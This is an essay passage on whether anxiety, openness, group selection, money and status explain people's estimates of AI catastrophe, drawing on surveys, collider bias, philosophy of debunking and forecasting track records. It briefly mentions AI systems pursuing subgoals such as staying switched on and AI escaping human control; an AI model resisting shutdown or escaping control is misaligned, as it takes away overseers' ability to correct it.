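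Surveys about mental health are a weak guide to how common mental health problems are in a group, because people who have these problems are more likely to respond. In *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, about 27% of respondents had a diagnosis of a depressive disorder, an anxiety disorder or ADHD. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems among 352 respondents, but that survey was designed to learn about the experiences of people with these problems, not to measure how common the problems were.

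On balance, effective altruists and rationalists do not seem to be unusually neurotic, and the men among them may be calmer than average. Whether alignment researchers are unusually neurotic is an open question, because the only evidence is a small survey with a doubtful norm. Even if they are, this would not show that the most anxious researchers give the highest probabilities. AE Studio has published the survey's anonymised data, so anyone could test whether neuroticism predicts researchers' views, though with 125 people the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more.

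A larger dataset covers readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, many of whom are rationalists. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom allowed their answers to be made public. If the public answers cover both anxiety and concern about AI, a sample of that size could detect a correlation as small as 0.04.

### Openness as the distinguishing trait

Some people have suggested that openness matters more than anxiety. A commenter on the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought both traits mattered, and suggested that open people, who are willing to consider strange and disturbing ideas, are especially drawn to arguments that the end is near.

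The data only partly support this. LessWrong readers and both AE Studio samples scored above their norms on openness, but a much larger 2018 survey of effective altruists found no clear difference. That survey's comparison group may also have been unusually open, since its members had volunteered for an online study of music. PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* describes a study that found that they were more open-minded than the general public, but the pledge has no particular connection with AI.

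Within effective altruism, openness does not seem to separate people who prioritise AI from those who don't. One member predicted that open people would favour AI safety, but when she analysed the 2018 survey data, she did not find that people who ranked it as the top priority were more open than people who would give it nothing. The survey's own analysts found that neither openness nor neuroticism was significantly linked to favouring long-term causes, including AI, over causes such as global poverty, after controlling for age and sex. People who were less inclined to imagine others' points of view were slightly more likely to favour long-term causes.

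Openness could also draw people towards either side. In the American survey by Stein and colleagues, open people had slightly more favourable attitudes to AI. Someone who enjoys strange ideas may be as ready to believe that AI will cure every disease as that it will kill everyone. Openness may therefore help explain who joins the debate about advanced AI, but it explains less well whether they give a high or a low probability.

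### Who answers the surveys

People who have joined one of these groups can also be more likely to be surveyed as experts. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics have suggested that this difference explains part of the gap between the two groups' estimates of AI extinction.

The difference in attendance is 33 percentage points, and the gap is 2.1 in log-odds. By a rough calculation, attendance would explain the whole gap only if people who had been to a meetup had log-odds about 6.4 higher than otherwise similar people who had not. Their odds would then be nearly 600 times as high, which is implausible. But the 42% covers experts on every subject, and the share may have been higher among AI specialists. If all the AI specialists had attended, attendees' odds would need to be only about ten times as high.

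High estimates could also lead people to attend. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous has a good reason to go to meetups where people discuss it.

Surveys of AI researchers face a different problem, because most of the people invited do not reply. AI Impacts had a response rate of 17% in 2022. If worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as others, and a share s of the replies come from worried researchers, the true share is

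**true share = s / ( s + k(1 − s) )**

In the 2023 survey, at least 38% of the researchers who replied gave a probability of 10% or more to outcomes as bad as extinction. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 23%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 17%. A commenter on one of these surveys thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation described the subject as progress in AI and did not mention risk. Calm researchers who enjoy predicting progress may instead have been more likely to reply, in which case the true share would be higher than 38%.

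The question a survey asks also affects who looks worried. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked for their biggest worry about AI. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation this year.

### Familiarity with the arguments

People in AI safety may also give higher estimates because they know more about the subject. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated how familiar they were with AI safety concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

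One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% of participants knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

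Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. The correlation is too weak to establish this, since familiarity explains only about 5% of the variance in answers about whether the risk is overstated. It could also arise because people who are already worried read more about AI safety.

A few safety researchers may have produced most of the correlation. Judging by the percentages for participants' jobs, there were only about eight, and most came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence (standard deviation 1.3), these two differences would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if there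 were no correlation among the other participants. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be a simple check.

Familiarity with ordinary machine learning was associated with slightly less concern. People may become less worried as they learn how current systems work, or they may choose to study current systems because they aren't worried about future ones.

Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Random assignment meant that worried people could not choose the warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a small, statistically insignificant shift towards concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so a comparison of two passages could reliably detect only a difference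 of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment could have missed a smaller effect, but it suggests that a five-minute passage rarely transforms an expert's opinion.

### Joining, absorbing and learning

A group may give high estimates because people who already gave high figures joined it (selection), because members adopted the views of those around them (socialisation), or because members encountered good arguments and changed their minds (learning). Socialisation and learning are hard to separate because a group influences which arguments its members read and which objections they hear.

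The best evidence would come from following people from before they joined, along with similar people who never did.

| Process | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| Temperament leads people to join | Future members already differ from others in anxiety or openness |
| Belief leads people to join | Future members already give higher probabilities |
| Socialisation | After joining, members' figures move towards those of their friends and colleagues, with few new reasons |
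| Learning | Figures change after people meet a particular argument, even among those who never join |
| Work on AI risk makes people anxious | Members' anxiety rises after they join |
| Some people leave | The group's average changes although nobody who stays has changed their answer |

No such study of AI safety seems to exist. The nearest evidence compares newer and longer-standing members at one point in time. In response to a comment, AE Studio checked whether effective altruists who had been involved for longer considered work on AI risk more promising, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the group strongly shapes people's views after they join. But members who disagreed with the group may have left, and recent recruits may have been more convinced from the start than earlier recruits.

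In the 2012 LessWrong survey, people who had been on the forum longer were more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a popular view there, and less likely to believe in God. Socialisation, learning or the departure of people who disagreed could each explain this. Repeating the survey does not show which explanation is right, because over half of the 2012 respondents had not taken part the year before.

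For one person, old forum posts, emails or friends' recollections may be enough to show what they believed before joining the group. If they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before they knew anyone in AI safety, they did not get the figure from the group. If they went from 1% to 20% in their first year in the group, it helps to ask which argument changed their mind and whether they can state the best reply to it.

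### How selection can create a false correlation

Suppose 400 people have heard the arguments about AI. Half are anxious and half are calm, and half of each are convinced that AI is dangerous, so temperament is unrelated to belief. Everyone joins an AI safety group except the 100 people who are both calm and unconvinced, because they have neither anxiety nor conviction as a reason to join.

| Members | Convinced | Not convinced | Share convinced |
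|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Calm | 100 | 0 | 100% |

All the calm members are convinced, but only half of the anxious ones are. A survey of the members would therefore find a correlation of −0.5 between anxiety and conviction, although the correlation is zero among the original 400. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises because anxiety and conviction each make people more likely to join, so a calm person who joins is nearly always convinced.

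Someone who compares members with outsiders will make the opposite mistake and conclude that anxiety makes people believe in the danger. Two thirds of the members are anxious and two thirds are convinced, while all the outsiders are calm and unconvinced.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If 60% of the anxious people and 40% of the calm people were convinced, the true correlation would be 0.2. With the same rule for joining, the correlation among members would be −0.4. So even if the calmest people in AI safety give the highest figures, anxiety could still influence P(doom). The calm but very concerned former poker player described earlier doesn't rule this out either, since calm people on a forum about AI risk are likely to be there because the arguments convinced them.

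Real groups do not have such strict rules. If calm, unconvinced people joined half as often as everyone else, the correlation among members would be only −0.17. The correlation also depends on how the reasons for joining combine. If anxiety and conviction each doubled the chance of joining, so that people with both were four times as likely to join as people with neither, there would be no correlation among members. If people usually joined only when they were both anxious and convinced, the false correlation would be positive.

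Researchers can't correct for selection without knowing who didn't join the group. A survey restricted to alignment researchers, like AE Studio's, is poorly suited to measuring the effect of temperament. A sample of everyone who has read a particular book or taken a particular course would be better.

### Optimists in industry

The same reasoning applies to people who build AI. Suppose 400 engineers are considering jobs at AI companies. Half are optimists by temperament and half are pessimists, and half of each group thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility. All of them take the jobs except the worried pessimists, who can't imagine that their work would turn out well.

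Optimism has no effect on what anyone believes about AI in this example. Within the companies, however, it goes with more concern, since half of the optimists are worried and none of the pessimists are. The worried pessimists never applied, so it would be a mistake to attribute an employee's high P(doom) to a gloomy disposition. Employees are also more optimistic and less worried than the people who stayed away, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that optimism had blinded them to the danger.

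There is little evidence on how closely this resembles real companies, where salaries and interesting work attract people of every temperament. Berg and colleagues found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organisations, but their questions measured general optimism, not optimism about AI. People who expect their efforts to succeed may be more willing to start an organisation, however serious they think the problem is. In Field's survey, industry participants were slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). But the survey included only about 14 industry participants, so the difference could easily be chance, and Field did not measure anyone's optimism.

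Departures affect a group's average estimate, as recruitment does. If two people on a team of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other eight put it at 2%, the average is 7.6%. If the two worried people resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, the average falls to 2% although nobody has become calmer or learned anything. A survey of AI companies should therefore include people who recently left and people who turned down jobs there because of the risks.

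## Decide what a psychological explanation says about the belief

If an assessor finds that someone's 20% estimate owes a good deal to an anxious temperament, it doesn't follow that AI is less dangerous than the person thinks. Anxious people are sometimes right about dangers that calm people dismiss. Drawing that conclusion would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from and ignoring the reasons for and against it.

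C. S. Lewis mocked this habit in "Bulverism", an essay from the 1940s. He complained that people no longer showed that an opponent was wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong. He named the habit after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who picked it up at the age of five. Bulver's father had argued that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis also gave the example of a man who claims to have a large bank balance. Studying the man's character can't show whether the claim is wishful thinking. Someone has to do the sum, and his psychology becomes relevant only if he got it wrong.

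No such sum exists for AI extinction. Listeners who can't check every step have to rely partly on the person giving the figure, so they can reasonably want to know how that person arrived at it.

### Beliefs that would be the same either way

A psychological explanation can remove some of the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* sets out the usual form of a debunking argument, following the philosopher Guy Kahane. The first premise is that a process that doesn't track the truth explains our belief, so we would hold it whether or not it was true. The second is that we should abandon a belief when we learn that it has this kind of explanation. For example, someone might believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then discover that they have a virus that causes this belief. Their conviction would no longer be evidence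 about sunlight, but sunlight could still be dangerous, and a dermatologist's measurements would be as reliable as before.

Anxiety has a much weaker effect than this virus. If it correlates at 0.2 with estimates of shared dangers, the top of the range suggested earlier, a person one standard deviation more anxious than average would give an estimate of about 7.3% if a person of average anxiety gives 5%. The first premise applies at most to the difference between those figures. An assessor who accepts the whole argument should therefore remove only that difference, as the adjustment with control hazards tries to do.

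The first premise would also rule out some reasonable beliefs. In an example by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it is now in the basement. They would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, but the belief is reasonable because bags rarely snag. Similarly, an AI sceptic might still say 0.1% if a sudden catastrophe were a year away, but that doesn't make the figure unreasonable if they have good grounds for thinking such catastrophes very unlikely.

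### When an irrelevant influence matters

Vavova (2016) proposes a different test in *Irrelevant Influences*. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. (The distinction is between statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on facts about the world.)

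Vavova calls something an irrelevant influence on a belief if it helped produce the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the belief. A person's anxiety has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone, but it does bear on whether they will panic in an exam.

Irrelevant influences have helped shape almost every belief, so they can't all be damaging. Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Mistaken" includes being overconfident, unreliable or irrational, as well as believing something false. "Independent" means that the reason can't depend on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

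She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and go home convinced that it works. The experimenters then email to say that they hid subliminal cues in half the participants' videos, and that everyone who saw those cues read the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell you which video you saw. You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have seen the video without cues. The experimenters can go on trusting their own reading of the data, because they have no reason to suspect that anyone has primed them.

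A psychological explanation is a reason to revise a belief only if it shows that the belief is probably mistaken, not just that it could be. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must have independent reason to think they are not mistaken, because nobody could satisfy it for their most basic beliefs. So "perhaps you're just a worrier" is no reason for anyone to lower their P(doom). A high score on an anxiety questionnaire would be a reason if there were also evidence that people with such scores overestimate this kind of danger.

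### Three objections and a grey area

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good evidence could consider themselves lucky if their upbringing had led them to the right answer. Vavova replies that this would allow people to ignore even the strongest evidence of error. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnotist's methods have nothing to do with the geography of Maine.

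Others appeal to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. One scientist may prefer simple theories, while another may care more about how much a theory explains. On this view, an anxious forecaster at 20% and a calm one at 2% could both be rational. But Vavova points out that people can violate their own standards, and learning about an influence on their beliefs can give them reason to suspect that they have. For example, a forecaster might insist on historical frequencies when estimating the risk of a pandemic but dismiss them when estimating the risk from AI, and permissivism would not make that inconsistency rational.

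In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White argues that discoveries like Cohen's are troubling only because they reveal disagreement with other intelligent people. Vavova replies that discovering an evil dictator had brainwashed everyone would be just as troubling, even though nobody would disagree. Similarly, if everyone found it hard to imagine human extinction, this would cause no disagreement among forecasters, but all their estimates could still be too low.

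Vavova's test is awkward for calm people. She concludes that Cohen should have become less confident, because one of the two groups had to be wrong and he had no independent reason to think that Oxford trained philosophers better than Harvard did. He could have kept his confidence if, for example, Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's had been boring, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly.

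Anxious and calm forecasters are in much the same position as Cohen. Nobody has shown that either group is better at judging risks to humanity, so calm people have as much reason to raise their estimates as anxious people have to lower theirs. If the correlation is 0.2, neither group has to change its estimates much, and people one standard deviation on either side of the average would both end up near 5%.

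Many real cases will be less clear than the hypnotist or the hidden cues. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence creates a worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person still has a reason to do something about it. Someone who suspects that temperament has affected their P(doom) could keep the figure for now, answer the questions about control hazards, and read the best case for the other side.

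### How much an anxious person's "high" is worth

The listener's problem is slightly different from the believer's. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe if companies carry on as they are. Someone then tells them that the risk is high. By Bayes' theorem,

**new odds = old odds × P("high" if the danger is real) / P("high" if it is not)**

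An anxious person might say the risk is high with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. Hearing this from them should multiply a listener's odds of danger by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which raises a 10% probability to about 11%. A more discerning person might say the same thing with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Hearing it from them should multiply the odds by five, which raises 10% to about 36%.

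The anxious person's statement is weak evidence of danger, so it shouldn't lower the listener's probability. It should do that only if the person says "high" more often when there is no danger than when there is. If the person is equally likely to say "high" in both cases, the listener should stay at 10%. A listener who drops to 5% because the warning came from an anxious person has committed the genetic fallacy.

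The same calculation applies to an optimist who has a 0.7 probability of saying "low" if the danger is real and a 0.8 probability if it is not.

| Speaker | Chance of saying "high" if the danger is real | Chance of saying "high" if it is not | 10% becomes, after "high" | 10% becomes, after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% | 6.9% |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 14% | 8.9% |
| Discerning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 5.8% |

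A person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is more informative when it goes against their temperament. An optimist's low estimate is therefore hardly reassuring, just as an anxious person's high estimate is hardly alarming. But a low estimate from an anxious person who has looked at AI is almost as reassuring as one from the discerning person.

Listeners often don't know whether a speaker is anxious or discerning. Suppose the two are equally likely. Hearing the speaker say "high" should then raise the listener's probability from 10% to 15%, which is well below the midpoint between 11% for an anxious speaker and 36% for a discerning one. The result is closer to 11% because anxious people say "high" much more often, so a listener who hears it should think there is about an 84% chance that the speaker is anxious.

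Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. Ten anxious people who had each judged the matter independently would together raise a probability of 10% to about 30%. If they all got their opinion from the same book, their ten opinions would be little more evidence than one. A listener who has already worked through all of a speaker's evidence and arguments should hardly change their estimate on hearing the speaker's conclusion, just as someone who has added up the bank balance in Lewis's example learns nothing more from the owner's confidence.

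Choosing the probabilities is the difficult part. Someone who already thinks AI is harmless may say that every worried person would have worried anyway, which assumes what they are trying to prove. The speaker's forecasts on other subjects are a better source. If the speaker rated as likely 40 of 50 events that happened and 35 of 50 that didn't, they would have the anxious person's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. They might still judge AI differently.

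### An essay on fear in the AI debate

In late 2022 a member of the rationalist community posted an essay on an online forum arguing that many readers were thinking about the end of the world to distract themselves from inner pain. The essayist compared this to alcoholism and described having done the same, to the point of severe depression. The essayist advised readers to stop strategising, notice physical sensations and gradually face the underlying fear.

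The essayist also offered a test: if people's bodies are in a state of emergency but nothing they do in the next few minutes will affect the threat, they are not seeing their situation accurately. One reader objected with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless they open a lock with a five-digit code. Trying every combination at one a second would take about 28 hours, so the prisoner's survival depends on what they do over hours, not minutes. Someone else replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help the prisoner either. That seems right, but it shows only that panic is useless. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may also panic uselessly, and the panic doesn't affect whether they have cancer.

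Much of the essay is a warning about what fear does to people's health and decisions, not a debunking argument, so that part doesn't need to meet Vavova's condition. The essayist said repeatedly that the danger might be real and the arguments for it correct. Several readers found that the warning described them well.

But the essayist also claimed that AI looks so threatening because intelligent people project their inner suffering onto the world. That is an explanation of the belief itself, and the replies give several reasons to doubt it:

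- At least two readers said that their inner experience was nothing like this, yet they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another worried about not being frightened enough.
- One reader recognised the description, thought the advice would have helped them in the past, and still believed that AI might kill everyone. If fear had been propping up the belief, it should have weakened when the fear did.
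- A critic pointed out that one could say the same to a baseball fan, or to anyone who cares about anything.

These are a few volunteers' accounts of themselves, so they don't show how common the pattern is. One reader asked for a list of perhaps a dozen signs, so that people could check which applied to them and the community could collect statistics. Those statistics would have been a start towards the independent evidence that Vavova's condition requires.

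The essayist instead treated the wish for an answer about the real danger as a symptom of the addiction. This makes the theory hard to test, because an objection can't help anyone decide whether it is true if people addicted to the game will object and people who aren't addicted will also object that the description is false.

A reader's story about environmentalism shows how to separate the cause of someone's distress from the question of whether the threat is real. Two of the reader's acquaintances seemed to have an anxiety disorder or something like it, but said they were distressed because humanity was going to destroy the world. The reader thought this explanation stopped them from getting help, but still regarded environmental damage as a real problem.

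Another commenter offered an explanation based on status. The commenter's friends announced the end of the world whenever a new AI model came out, apparently competing to be the most worried because that made them look the most perceptive. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether people give higher probabilities of catastrophe in front of their friends than in an anonymous survey.

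### Temperament, money and status as explanations of optimism

Critics of low estimates use the same kinds of explanation. They might say that a cheerful person can't picture disaster, that an engineer with shares in an AI company doesn't want to believe in a danger that could make those shares worthless, or that an official avoids talking about extinction for fear of looking silly. One disillusioned effective altruist wrote that money and closeness to power had tempted many in that community, and cited their questionable conduct in hedge funds and cryptocurrency.

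The temperament explanation is weak. Hengen and Alpers found a link between optimism and lower estimates of everyday worries, but it disappeared once they controlled for anxiety. There is also no good evidence that a cheerful disposition by itself leads people to underestimate dangers to humanity.

There is better independent evidence that money influences conclusions. Reviews of medical research have found that trials funded by a drug's manufacturer favour the drug more often than other trials do. That gives someone with a large financial stake in AI a reason to distrust their own low estimate of the risk, even if they are sure they reached it honestly.

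Showing that money explains a particular person's figure is harder. Amodei and Hubinger both work for Anthropic, and both give figures of 10% or more. Critics can explain high figures by money too, since a company may want its product to seem powerful and a safety researcher's salary depends on there being a risk to reduce. If financial interest can explain a 1% and a 20% equally well, it is no reason to discount one more than the other.

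The explanation makes a clearer prediction about changes over time. If financial interest lowers people's estimates, a person's estimate should fall when they acquire shares and rise when they sell, even without a new argument about AI. Statements the person made before joining the industry are especially useful, because comparing employees with outsiders mixes up the effect of money with differences between people who take the jobs and people who don't.

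### Arguments without their author

Listeners can avoid much of this by asking for the argument behind a figure. In *Varieties of Doom*, the writer recalls sometimes giving a P(doom) of 12% in private, while warning that "doom" combined several ideas. The writer rejects a convention that anyone above 10% is a "doomer" whose figure already settles what to do about AI. The essay treats doom as having many interconnected parts.

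Here is an invented example of how someone could arrive at 12%. They think there is a 60% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything this century, a 40% chance that people will lose control of it if it does, and a 50% chance that this would lead to extinction:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. A listener who agrees with the first two probabilities but puts the last at 10% gets 2.4% overall. The speaker and listener can then discuss why an AI system that had escaped human control would or wouldn't kill everyone, without either needing to know how anxious the other is.

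Temperament can still affect which arguments a person presents. An anxious author may remember the alarming experiments and forget the reassuring ones, and an optimistic author may do the reverse. The selection can mislead even if every experiment is genuine. So besides checking each step of an argument, a reader needs to look for what a capable opponent would add and see whether people of different temperaments disagree about the same step.

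### What the resolved XPT questions show

A track record would be the most direct evidence of whose judgment to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

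| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

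The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results probably reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so a realistic estimate is that together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1. The results also concern only how capable AI would become, so someone could have predicted all of them and still be wrong about whether capable AI is dangerous.

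But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. General optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain both errors. A tendency to expect little change can help a forecaster on one subject and hurt on another, so an assessor can't conclude that people with that tendency generally have better judgment.

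Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Yet individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A calm person who always expected things to stay as they were could therefore have scored well without knowing anything about the subjects.

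Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This counts equally against attributing high or low estimates of existential risk to generally poor judgment.

But it does not rule out a modest link between good judgment and risk estimates, because accuracy scores are noisy. If their reliability were only 0.26, as it was for the probability forecasts Zhu and colleagues studied, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, barely large enough to detect with 169 people.

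More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but a no will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought no was likely.
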